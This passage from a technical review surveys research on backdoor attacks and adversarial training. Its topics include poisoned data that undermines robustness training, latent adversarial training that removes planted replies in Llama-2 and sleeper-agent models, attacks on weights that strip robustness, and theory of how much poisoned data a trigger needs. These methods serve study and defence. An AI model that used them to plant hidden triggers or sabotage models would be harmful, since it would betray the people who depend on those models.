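The evidence for this explanation is thin. A NeurIPS reviewer called the analysis of causes too preliminary because it rested on an image example. One of the paper's own results also fits the explanation poorly. Weng and colleagues class a trigger that removes the blue from a small region as non-robust, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer preferred a narrower claim, that robust models use different features and therefore tend to pick up triggers that consistently accompany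 one class.

### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested two forms of adversarial training against triggers confined to a small patch and triggers spread over the whole image. The usual form changes pixel values by up to ε, while the spatial form moves pixels slightly, which warps the image. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results with those of the 2023 journal version, which includes more attacks.

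| Trigger | Training with changed pixel values | Training with moved pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | Success rises with ε up to 12/255, then falls to near zero at 16/255 | Near zero at the smallest size tested |
| Faint picture blended over the image | Near zero at 4/255 | Backdoor remains |
| Faint wave pattern over the image | Near zero at 12/255 | Backdoor remains |
| Slight warping of the image | Backdoor largely removed | Backdoor largely removed |

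Choosing the right perturbation also preserves more accuracy. Against the patch, spatial training reduced the attack's success from 100 to 3 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.8 to 84.2 per cent. The usual form of adversarial training needed perturbations of 16/255 to stop the same attack, which reduced clean accuracy to about 70 per cent. Against the blended picture, perturbations of only 4/255 cut the attack's success from 98.5 to 4.6 per cent, with clean accuracy at 87.2 per cent.

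Most of this follows from the min-max problem. Small changes to pixel values can cancel a faint overlay but not a bold patch. Moving the pixels distorts the patch, which is how Gao and colleagues explain the success of spatial training. Cancelling does not explain why the patch stopped working at 16/255, since a change of that size is far too small to hide a checkerboard. The search for the worst case also matters. Random warping that lowered accuracy about as much as spatial training left the patch working on 45 per cent of images.

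Weng and colleagues tried a perturbation of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their trigger still succeeded every time. Gao and colleagues are therefore a little unfair to call the 2020 findings incomplete for ignoring the size of the perturbation. The two groups' results might disagree because Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times as large a share of the data, or because they used a different network. The amount of poison also limits spatial training. In the journal version, a setting that worked against most patches with false labels failed once 10 per cent of the data was poisoned.

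### Poisoning the defence itself

Poisoned data can also undermine the protection that adversarial training should give against adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker shifts every training feature in Tao and colleagues' simple model by 0.2 towards its own class. The weak features now average 0.3 instead of 0.1. The inner problem of adversarial training subtracts 0.2, which leaves 0.1, the same average that ordinary training uses on clean data. Adversarial training therefore produces the same classifier as ordinary training, and it is just as vulnerable to attack. Tao and colleagues prove this for the model in general and call the changes "hypocritical" because they make the training data look easier to classify.

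To test the idea, researchers slightly altered every training image in four datasets, then adversarially trained classifiers on the altered images. The last two columns show accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, original data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Under attack, original data | Under attack, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
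| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Unlike a backdoor, this poisoning attack has no trigger or target class. It makes the network weaker against adversarial examples in general. Under PGD with 20 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.6 to 37.6 per cent. Clean accuracy rose in every case, so an owner who checked only that might think the poisoned data were better.

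The remedy is to train with a larger perturbation limit, ε. In the example, adversarial training with ε = 0.3 removes the strengthened weak features. Tao and colleagues also prove that, for any data, adversarial training on the poisoned data with twice the attacker's limit controls the worst-case loss on the clean data at the attacker's limit. On CIFAR-10, raising the limit from 8/255 to 14/255 brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.6 per cent, slightly above its level with the original data and the usual limit. Clean accuracy was 80.0 per cent, and finding a suitable limit took extra training runs. The attack also needed control of most of the data. When 80 per cent of the images were untouched, accuracy under PGD was 50.6 per cent, about the same as without poisoning.

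Adversarial training can go wrong in a similar way without an attacker. Fast versions replace PGD with a single step, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and sometimes the network suddenly overfits to FGSM. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to a backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy on PGD examples fell from 26.0 per cent at an earlier checkpoint to zero in the final network, while accuracy on clean images rose from 54.7 to 80.8 per cent. The final network classified 76.6 per cent of FGSM examples correctly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the FGSM changes had come to contain a pattern for each class, which the network used like a backdoor trigger, except that it pointed to the correct label. Fine-tuning on clean data helped only temporarily, but a penalty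 on unusually large or small weights kept training stable.

### Training when nobody knows the trigger

Weng and Gao each ran adversarial training on data that included the poisoned examples. A user who receives a finished model, by contrast, can train it further on clean data but does not know which inputs trigger the backdoor.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried moving the perturbation from the input to a hidden layer. If h computes the features at that layer and g computes the output from them, the inner problem becomes

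max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

A change in feature space might activate a backdoor even when nobody can find an input that does. Training the network to give the correct output despite that change could then weaken the backdoor.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, four triggered by patches and four by natural features already present in some images. They then fine-tuned it on clean images with input perturbations, latent perturbations or random latent noise, and measured how well each method combined clean accuracy with removal of the backdoors. The improvement from latent perturbations was 68 per cent greater than from input perturbations for patches, but only 1.5 per cent greater for natural features. Natural features are closer to the case where class membership is the trigger, so the small difference suggests that latent perturbations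 may have little advantage over input perturbations against that kind of attack.

Results on a language model were less consistent. Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7b-chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, then trained it further on 10,000 ordinary examples without the keywords. Latent perturbations removed the planted replies better on one dataset, but perturbations of the word representations worked better on the other. In some configurations and at some stopping points, the further training made the model more likely to produce the planted replies, as shown by a lower loss on them. This happened with both kinds of adversarial perturbation and with random noise, so the search for worst-case perturbations cannot be the whole cause.

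*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from the "sleeper agents" experiment of Hubinger and colleagues, in which adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted latent perturbations, which push the model towards a particular kind of unwanted reply rather than just away from the good one. The defender has to describe the bad behaviour roughly but does not need to know the trigger.

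Adding latent perturbations reportedly made direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, much better at removing backdoors. For one of the backdoors, however, ordinary replies improved less with the perturbations. The average reward score on prompts without the trigger rose from 2.64 to 3.08 with them and to 3.56 without them.

### Defending against both threats

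Gao and colleagues combined the two forms of adversarial training because each stops some triggers but not others. Their composite training changes pixel values and moves pixels. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced average backdoor success from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. Neural attention distillation, a repair method that needs some clean data, left backdoor success at 7.8 per cent but kept clean accuracy at 88.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100, composite training lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked on 22.9 per cent of images.

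Weng and colleagues suggested following adversarial training with neural cleansing, which reconstructs possible triggers and retrains the network to ignore them. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the success rate of a complex trigger from 92.7 to 1.2 per cent. In ordinary networks, the rate fell only from 99.7 to 39.3 per cent. But the ordinary networks had learned from false labels and the adversarially trained ones from correct labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

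A third approach uses the backdoor's effect on adversarial examples. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked backdoored CIFAR-10 networks without aiming at a particular wrong class. The networks assigned most of the resulting examples to the backdoor's target class, whereas examples made for a clean network were spread about evenly over all classes. The examples also had features similar to those of images with the trigger. Fine-tuning on them with correct labels therefore works much like fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the trigger, even though the defender has never seen the trigger. As the backdoor fades, the procedure becomes normal adversarial training and starts to make the network robust to adversarial examples.

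Niu and colleagues describe this connection as ubiquitous, but *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) warns against relying on it to test for backdoors. The paper concludes from its experiments that a model may have a backdoor even when it does not assign untargeted adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class. Attacks aimed at that class did find alternative triggers, though some of these may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor.

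### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

The experiments cannot settle whether some better method would always give both kinds of robustness. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, approached this mathematically. They study backdoors used as watermarks, which a model's owner plants in order to recognise stolen copies. They prove that every classification task allows at least one of the following:

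- a watermark, meaning an accurate model together with queries that look like ordinary data and that anyone using the model will often answer wrongly, though someone who trained a model independently could answer them well;
- an adversarial defence, meaning a way to train an accurate model that either answers an attacker's queries with few errors or recognises them as an attack;
- a transferable attack, meaning queries that look ordinary but fool every defender with comparable resources.

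The argument is roughly that if no defence exists, an attacker can always find ordinary-looking queries that cause errors. Those queries work as a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them, and as a transferable attack if no model can.

The theorem's "at least one" allows a task to have both a watermark and a defence, and Głuch and colleagues construct tasks that do. The theorem therefore does not establish that resistance to adversarial examples must leave a network open to backdoors. The watermark in those tasks is secure only against adversaries with limited computing time. The theorem also allows any training method and any kind of query, so it can't be used to predict what adversarial training with a particular ε will do to a patch.

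### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent direct tests of how adversarial training affects backdoors have given conflicting results. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis, reports that on handwritten digits a backdoor succeeded every time after ordinary training and at most 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7 per cent of its training examples wrong, compared with 2 per cent on clean data. The difference equals the poisoned share, which suggests that the network did not learn the false labels. Weng and colleagues had found the opposite effect on digits, but their poisoned examples had correct labels, so the network could learn the trigger without contradicting anything else in the images.

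*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested another backdoor on CIFAR-10 with three network designs. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the backdoor's success. The 2020 result has therefore not held in general. Adversarial training sometimes removes a backdoor, and when it doesn't, it does not necessarily strengthen the backdoor. Still, good accuracy on adversarial examples is no evidence that a network is free of backdoors.

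These tests mostly concern triggers added to an image. If the trigger is membership of a class, small perturbations do not remove it, because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. Berta and colleagues instead used adversarial training to help detect such backdoors. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training company and compares it with clean and poisoned models that the authority has trained itself. Their test was most reliable when the authority asked for adversarial training, which often let it separate clean models from poisoned ones completely.

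## How the effect varies with depth and width

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 varied depth and width separately to test whether larger networks, which have more weights in which to store a planted behaviour, are easier to attack. Deeper networks were mostly easier to attack in both experiments, but wider networks were easier to attack in only one, though the two experiments tested almost entirely different sizes.

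### Sixteen cat neurons that show a fish

In their first experiment, the "catfish" neuron, Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 classifiers of the VGG type, a plain stack of convolutional layers, one for each combination of four depths and four widths. They applied Gradient Slingshots to each so that feature visualisation of the cat neuron would show a photograph of a goldfish. The depths follow the standard VGG designs of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers. Each width scales the number of channels in every layer by the same factor. The narrowest networks have 8 channels in the first layer and 64 in the last, and the widest have the standard 64 and 512.

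To measure how closely each visualisation resembled the goldfish, they used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). A pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalise a good copy that had merely shifted sideways. LPIPS feeds both images through a separate trained network, here AlexNet, and compares the activations:

d(x, t) = Σ over layers l of the average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l(x) − a_l(t))‖²

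Here a_l(x) is the vector of layer l's activations at one position, scaled to unit length. The weights w_l, fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike, multiply each channel separately. Identical images score 0. Like the first term of the feature-collision objective, LPIPS is a distance in feature space, but it uses the features of an unattacked network.

Each cell below gives the average distance from the goldfish over 100 visualisations, followed by the change in the network's accuracy in percentage points.

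| VGG design | 8 channels in first layer | 16 channels | 32 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 layers | 0.17; −50.84 | 0.08; −23.20 | 0.04; −10.16 | 0.03; −4.93 |
| 13 layers | 0.10; −45.01 | 0.07; −37.62 | 0.04; −5.19 | 0.02; −3.05 |
| 16 layers | 0.08; −38.19 | 0.03; −10.28 | 0.04; −4.64 | 0.04; −2.23 |
| 19 layers | 0.14; −30.47 | 0.04; −9.78 | 0.03; −4.20 | 0.02; −2.29 |

In the shallowest, narrowest network, the attack reached a distance of 0.17 and accuracy fell by 50.84 points, so the network misclassified more than half the test images. In the deepest, widest one, the distance was 0.02 and accuracy fell by only 2.29 points. Even 0.17 is close compared with the result for the Dalmatian in ResNet-50, where the attack reduced the distance only from 0.69 to 0.59, although those images were much larger.

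At every depth, each doubling of the width reduced the loss of accuracy. Adding layers usually reduced it too, but the 13-layer network with 16 channels lost 14 points more than the 11-layer one. The distances were less regular. Among the narrowest networks, the distance fell to 0.08 at 16 layers and rose again to 0.14 at 19. Bareeva and colleagues suggest "shattered gradients" as a possible cause, where the gradients in a deep network come to resemble noise and make the network harder to train. Among the widest networks, the distances are so small and close together that their order means little.

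However, the comparison favours width because the experiment varied width far more than depth. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the total. The widest networks have about 64 times as many convolutional weights as the narrowest. The deepest have only about 1.7 times as many as the shallowest of the same width, partly because some of the added layers use very small filters.

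Adding depth was a fairly efficient use of weights. The 19-layer network with 32 channels lost 4.20 points, slightly less than the 4.93 points lost by the 11-layer network with 64 channels, which has about 2.4 times as many weights. One step down, the corresponding losses were 9.78 and 10.16 points. Adding width was a better use of extra weights only in the narrowest networks.

According to Bareeva and colleagues, width helps because the network has to memorise a picture. Convolutional filters normally keep the patterns that help with classification and discard other detail, and a wider network has more filters to store that detail. This would also explain why the copies were nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels across, while ResNet-50 reproduced only parts of its Dalmatian. If so, the width an attacker needs should depend on image size, which the catfish experiment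 kept fixed.

The 100 visualisations show how much the picture varies for one attacked network, but not how much the result would vary if someone trained and attacked the network again. The 37.62-point loss in the second row may therefore be a quirk of one network. Bareeva and colleagues also used the same balance between manipulation and preservation for all 16 networks, and some of the narrow ones might have kept more accuracy with a different balance.

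### Small weight changes that remove robustness

In the second experiment, the attacker tries to undo a defence. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, start with a network that adversarial training has made fairly robust. They look for small changes to its weights that leave its accuracy on ordinary images about the same but make it much easier to fool with adversarial examples. They call this an adversarial parameter attack and measure its success by the adversarial rate:

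adversarial rate = γ₁ × (1 − γ₂)

Here γ₁ is the accuracy after the attack divided by the accuracy before it, and γ₂ is the same ratio for robustness. Both ratios are capped at 1. A perfect attack keeps all the accuracy and removes all the robustness, which gives a rate of 1.

For example, Yu and colleagues' VGG19 network correctly classified 80 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 45 per cent of adversarial examples with pixel changes of up to 8/255. When they let each weight change by up to 4 per cent of its own value, these figures fell to 77 and 30 per cent, so the rate was 77/80 × (1 − 30/45), or 0.32. They count an attack as failed if it leaves less than 90 per cent of the original accuracy.

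On VGG19, random changes of the same size already gave a rate of 0.17, so searching for harmful changes only about doubled it. On ResNet56, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, random changes gave a rate of only 0.01, but the attack reached 0.45. With a limit of 10 per cent, the attack's rate was 0.79 on VGG19 and 0.98 on ResNet56.

In that last case, ResNet56's accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 49 to 1 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 83 to 87 per cent. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so an attack that undoes the training may restore some of it. An owner who tested only ordinary images would think the network had improved, as with the "hypocritical" poisoned data of Tao and colleagues.

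The proofs and tables in the 2022 paper concern one robust training method. The conference version, *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023), reports that robustness also falls significantly in networks trained with other robust methods.

### Adding layers and adding channels

Yu and colleagues then made VGG19 deeper at the same width, or wider at the same depth, and repeated the attack. The accuracy columns show the effect of the attack with the 4 per cent limit.

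| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Adversarial rate, 4% limit | Adversarial rate, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 80% → 77% | 45% → 30% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 8 more layers | 80% → 78% | 47% → 32% | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 16 more layers | 78% → 75% | 44% → 27% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 24 more layers | 79% → 73% | 43% → 20% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 32 more layers | 76% → 71% | 44% → 19% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
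| 1.25 times as wide | 80% → 76% | 42% → 29% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 81% → 77% | 41% → 30% | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 2 times as wide | 78% → 74% | 44% → 31% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 times as wide | 80% → 76% | 44% → 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With the 4 per cent limit, adding 32 layers raised the rate from 0.32 to 0.53, though the first eight made no difference. Widening the network left the rate between 0.26 and 0.30, slightly below the original 0.32. Yu and colleagues also measured robustness by estimating how far each image lay from the nearest class boundary. By that measure, adding 32 layers raised the rate less, from 0.36 to 0.48, and the wider networks ranged from 0.25 to 0.35.

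It is unclear how much of the increase with depth is due to the attack itself. If a disturbance grows as it passes through more layers, random changes would also do more harm in a deeper network, but Yu and colleagues report the effect of random changes only for VGG19 and ResNet56, not for the enlarged networks. The attack also became easier to notice, because the two deepest networks lost six and five points of clean accuracy, compared with three for VGG19.

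### The depth theorem and its conditions

Yu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a deep enough network always has weights nearby that keep its accuracy and remove nearly all its robustness. The theorem covers networks with L hidden layers of equal width, ReLU neurons and no biases, in which the attacker may change each weight by up to γ. In simplified form, it assumes that:

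- the gradient of each class score with respect to the input never exceeds a fixed size, √A;
- for a large enough share of inputs, every neuron in a layer affects the gap between the correct score and each other score by at least a minimum amount;
- for a large enough share of inputs, a signal passed back from a layer to the input keeps at least a minimum fraction of its strength;
- at each layer, the activations of ordinary inputs occupy only a low-dimensional part of feature space, and enough of them are non-zero.

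The last condition lets the attacker preserve accuracy. If ordinary inputs never use certain directions in feature space, the attacker can change how the next layer responds to those directions without changing the network's output on any ordinary input. An adversarial example can then move the features in one of those directions and get a much larger response than before. Tyukin and colleagues' added neuron, which stayed at zero on the validation images, relied on a similar unused part of feature space.

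Each layer contributes a positive amount to a sum S, and the theorem guarantees an adversarial rate of at least

S / (4A + S)

If the minimums in the conditions are the same for every layer, S grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A guaranteed rate of 0.5 requires S = 4A, and a rate of 0.9 requires S = 36A, which takes about nine times as many layers. Each layer's contribution to S is proportional to γ², so if the permitted weight change is halved, the network needs about four times as many layers for the same guarantee.

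This argument holds only if A and the minimums stay fixed as the network gets deeper. Gradients in real networks often grow or shrink with depth, in which case adding layers may never produce the predicted rate. The theorem also defines robustness as the average squared gap between scores divided by an average squared gradient, whereas the main experiment counts correct answers on adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues say they could not yet prove the result for the boundary-distance measure they used in their other test. The theorem therefore makes the measured increase from 0.32 to 0.53 plausible but does not predict its size.

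They prove that if a network with a single hidden layer is wide enough, small weight changes exist that do not reduce accuracy but leave at least half of all inputs with an adversarial example nearby. This does not imply any increase for the VGG19 in their experiment, where 55 per cent of images were already misclassified under attack, so the flat results for width do not contradict the theorem. Yu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra channels are largely redundant, so widening the network gives the attack few new directions to use.

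### Attacking a single class

One version of the attack comes much closer to making a network misread stop signs. It is designed to make the network misclassify ordinary images of one class while preserving accuracy and robustness on the other nine. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images after the attack.

| Largest change to a weight | VGG19, attacked class | VGG19, other classes | ResNet56, attacked class | ResNet56, other classes |
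|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 77% | 52% | 82% |
| 4% | 3% | 78% | 35% | 81% |
| 6% | 1% | 79% | 10% | 81% |
| 8% | 1% | 80% | 4% | 81% |
| 10% | 1% | 80% | 1% | 80% |

With the 10 per cent limit, both networks correctly classified only about 1 per cent of unaltered images from the attacked class, while the other classes kept 45 or 46 per cent accuracy on adversarial examples. Making a network misclassify one class thus took smaller weight changes than removing its robustness in general.

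The attack has a source class but no target class, because its objective counts any wrong answer as a success. A stop sign might be classified as a speed-limit sign, a yield sign or something else, and Yu and colleagues do not report which labels the images received. With only ten classes, the damage is easy to see, since VGG19's overall accuracy would fall from 80 to about 72 per cent.

They did not repeat this version on deeper or wider copies of VGG19. ResNet56 has almost three times as many layers as VGG19 and resisted better at every limit below 10 per cent, the opposite of what the depth experiment would suggest. But the two networks also differ in width and connections, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

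### Why the two experiments disagree about width

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two experiments barely overlap. The widest catfish networks have the standard VGG width, which is where Yu and colleagues began. If extra width helps an attacker up to about that point and then stops helping, both results could be right. Gains in the catfish experiment were already smaller near the top of the range, where the last doubling of width reduced the distance from the goldfish by at most 0.02. The experiments share only one depth, 19 layers, so they don't form a single continuous test of depth either.

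The attacks also have different requirements. Gradient Slingshots has to store an image, and extra channels provide room for it. The adversarial parameter attack instead has to find directions in which the network is fragile, and channels that mostly duplicate existing ones may not add any.

Bareeva and colleagues also attacked normally trained networks and set no fixed limit on how far a weight could move, whereas Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks and kept every weight close to its original value. A narrow catfish network could therefore lose half its accuracy and still be included in the results. At least eight of the 16 catfish attacks would count as failures under Yu and colleagues' 90 per cent rule, all of them on networks narrower than the standard design. Much of the benefit of width in the catfish experiment comes from preventing such large losses of accuracy,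 which Yu and colleagues' experiment excludes from the start.

Neither experiment measures how often natural images of another class trigger the neuron. The catfish distance describes a synthetic picture, and CIFAR-10 has no fish class, so its photographs can't show whether the cat neuron now responds to real fish. The adversarial rate describes deliberately altered images. The single-class attack does use natural images, but only on one version of each network.

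### Natural images and spare capacity

A test with natural triggers in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to the idea that width matters. The test used federated learning, in which many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. A small share of the users were attackers, who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. A narrower version of the network was harder to backdoor.

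This backdoor is closer to a class-membership trigger than a goldfish in a visualisation is, because an unaltered photograph sets off the error. However, Wang and colleagues chose pictures of a kind that is rare in the training and test data, so their backdoor covers only one unusual part of the airplane class. A network might need more or less spare capacity to misclassify every airplane.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a clearer effect of total size in models that learn from images paired with text. It measures a backdoor by how much more similar the features of images with the trigger are to each other than those of ordinary images, in standard deviations. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Those with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models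 were therefore more vulnerable on average, and more consistently so. The variation at 5 million parameters is a reason to distrust experiments that train only one network of each size. The test did not separate depth from width.

Two papers link backdoors to a model's spare capacity, which is not quite the same as its size. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) concludes that a model must make its decision function considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that a model without enough flexibility cannot learn one. In its experiments, simpler models could remain unaffected by the backdoor and still be highly accurate on clean data, although a larger share of poisoned data or a more visible trigger narrowed the range in which this worked. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, a backdoor becomes possible once there are enough dimensions beyond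 those the data need.

Tyukin and colleagues' advice to use narrower layers fits these findings, but the layers must still be wide enough for the ordinary task. The narrowest catfish networks were hard to manipulate without breaking them, but narrow networks also tend to be less accurate even without an attack.

### Comparisons between named architectures

Most other evidence comes from running the same attack on several well-known architectures. These differ in much more than size, including how their layers connect and what kind of layers they use, and sometimes the user also retrains different weights.

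In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny, and which network looked safer depended on the trigger. A faint picture blended over the whole image worked about equally well on all three. The small patch from the 2017 attack worked particularly well on VGG19-BN, but that network was generally the hardest to backdoor with the three attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. VGG19-BN and PreAct-ResNet18 have almost the same depth, so depth can hardly explain the difference between them.

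Wu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and poisoned images and found the images that most strongly activated each neuron. They scored each layer by the highest share of poisoned images among any one neuron's top images, so a layer scores 1 if at least one neuron's top images are all poisoned. The scores closely followed the attacks' success rates. The scores were fairly stable in the two networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, but varied widely in VGG19-BN and were sometimes very low even near the output. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's signal as it passes through the network, but describe these observations as preliminary. Removing the shortcuts from one of the residual networks would test this more directly.

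In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found a different ranking with transfer learning. They trained 11,120 backdoored models using VGG-19, ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG was usually the most vulnerable and AlexNet the least. With 0.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, a patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images worked better on VGG than on ResNet-152, which has eight times as many layers. Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its capacity, since it has the most neurons of the four.

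Abad and colleagues' results for AlexNet show how hard it is to isolate the effect of capacity. When they froze its feature extractor and trained only the last layer, the attack almost never worked. It began to work once they also retrained the other layers of the classifier. AlexNet's classifier is very similar to VGG's, so its size cannot explain the difference between the two networks. Abad and colleagues suspect dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and is placed at different points in the two networks, but they are not certain.

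The training setup may also have contributed. Abad and colleagues left the batch-normalisation layers trainable in the other three networks, but AlexNet had no such layers. These layers rescale activations throughout the network, so retraining them can alter the features even when the convolutional filters stay frozen. The number of layers that can change during an attack is separate from the network's depth, and this distinction also applies to Saha and colleagues' test of retraining one layer or three.

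Recent work still tests named designs. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) tests a backdoor attack on ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG13-BN and three kinds of transformer, which compare patches of an image with one another. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use the same type of building block and the same channel widths, so comparing them comes much closer to a test of depth than any comparison with VGG or a transformer.

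## Theory of what a backdoor costs in data and trigger strength

An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data wants to poison few examples and use a weak trigger, meaning one that moves an input only a short distance in input space. Several recent papers derive how much stronger the trigger must be when the attacker poisons fewer examples. The answer depends heavily on whether the network's features adapt during training.

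### Features that stay put and features that adapt

In the transfer-learning attacks, the developer froze the feature extractor. But features can stay nearly fixed even when every weight is free to change. Theorists call this lazy training. The opposite case is feature learning, in which the features change substantially to fit the data.

The width of a layer and the scaling of its output determine whether training changes the features or leaves them almost fixed. Suppose a layer has m neurons and the network's score is the sum of their outputs divided by √m. If training shifts every neuron's output by a small amount δ in the helpful direction, the score changes by m × δ/√m, or √m × δ. To change the score by 1, each neuron has to shift by only 1/√m, which is 0.01 for a layer of 10,000 neurons. The features in a very wide layer therefore hardly move, and training amounts to fitting a linear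 model to fixed features. If the sum is divided by m instead, the score changes by δ, so each neuron has to shift by 1 however wide the layer is, and the features adapt.

A lazy network can only use the features it started with to recognise a trigger, while a network that learns features can develop one for the trigger, as the traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues did.

### The budget curve

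Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, reduced the problem to a single neuron that they could solve exactly. Their inputs come from two classes of equal size. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, so its examples scatter around an average according to the bell curve. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds αv to each example and relabels it as the target class. Here v is a fixed direction and α is the trigger strength. The neuron computes

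f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

and picks the source class if the result is positive and the target class if it is negative. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares a single feature, u · x, so it responds to inputs that lie far out along the direction u. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, which is +1 or −1.

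In the lazy version, β is zero and only the linear part remains. In the feature-learning version, u points along the trigger, with a correction for the shape of the clouds. For each version, Seddik and Seddik derived the budget curve, which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate for each share of poisoned data.

In the lazy version, the poisons tilt w against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test input lies α further along that direction, so its score drops by an amount proportional to πα². With feature learning, the poisons also make β negative, by an amount proportional to πα². The squared feature of a triggered input is itself about α², so the score drops by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep the same success rate with fewer poisons, the attacker has to hold πα² constant in the first case and πα⁴ in the second:

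- lazy training: α grows as π^(−1/2)
- feature learning: α grows as π^(−1/4)

With 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be 10 times stronger (√100) in the lazy case, but only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root of 100) with feature learning.

The gap in trigger strength between the lazy case and feature learning is also large in absolute terms. For a neuron that classifies 93 per cent of clean inputs correctly and an attacker who wants 90 per cent success, poisoning one source-class example in 10,000 requires a trigger about 250 times the standard deviation of the noise in the lazy case and 19 times with feature learning, according to the formulas. If the attacker poisons one in a million, the figures are about 2,500 and 60. No real image could contain the strongest of these triggers, because pixel values have a fixed range.

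Feature learning lets the attack succeed with less poisoned data or a weaker trigger, but the highest success rate it can reach stays the same. Success levels off as the trigger grows, because random variation between inputs means a few triggered ones are still classified correctly. This ceiling is 98.5 per cent in the 93 per cent example. The formula puts it at 97.7 per cent or higher whenever the poisoned share is small, so the ceiling hardly limits an attacker.

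Clean accuracy barely changes either. The poisons make the neuron slightly worse on the source class and slightly better on the target class, and to a first approximation these effects cancel in the average. Checking each class separately would in principle reveal the shift, but in the same example, poisoning 1 per cent of the source class lowers accuracy on that class by only about 0.3 percentage points.

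### From one neuron to image data

The exact solution assumes unlimited training data, Gaussian noise, a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a trigger of the same strength in training and in use. Seddik and Seddik also set u by hand, whereas a real network would have to find it. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 64 and 95 per cent of the maximum, and the attack's success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the best achievable. A much smaller overlap would often be enough. For example, with one source-class example in 10,000 poisoned, the −1/4 law applies once the overlap exceeds roughly a tenth of its maximum.

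The comparison's claim about lazy networks is less well supported. The proof shows that a single neuron with a frozen random feature behaves almost like a linear classifier when inputs have many dimensions. But a wide lazy network has thousands of frozen features, and their small responses to the trigger might add up.

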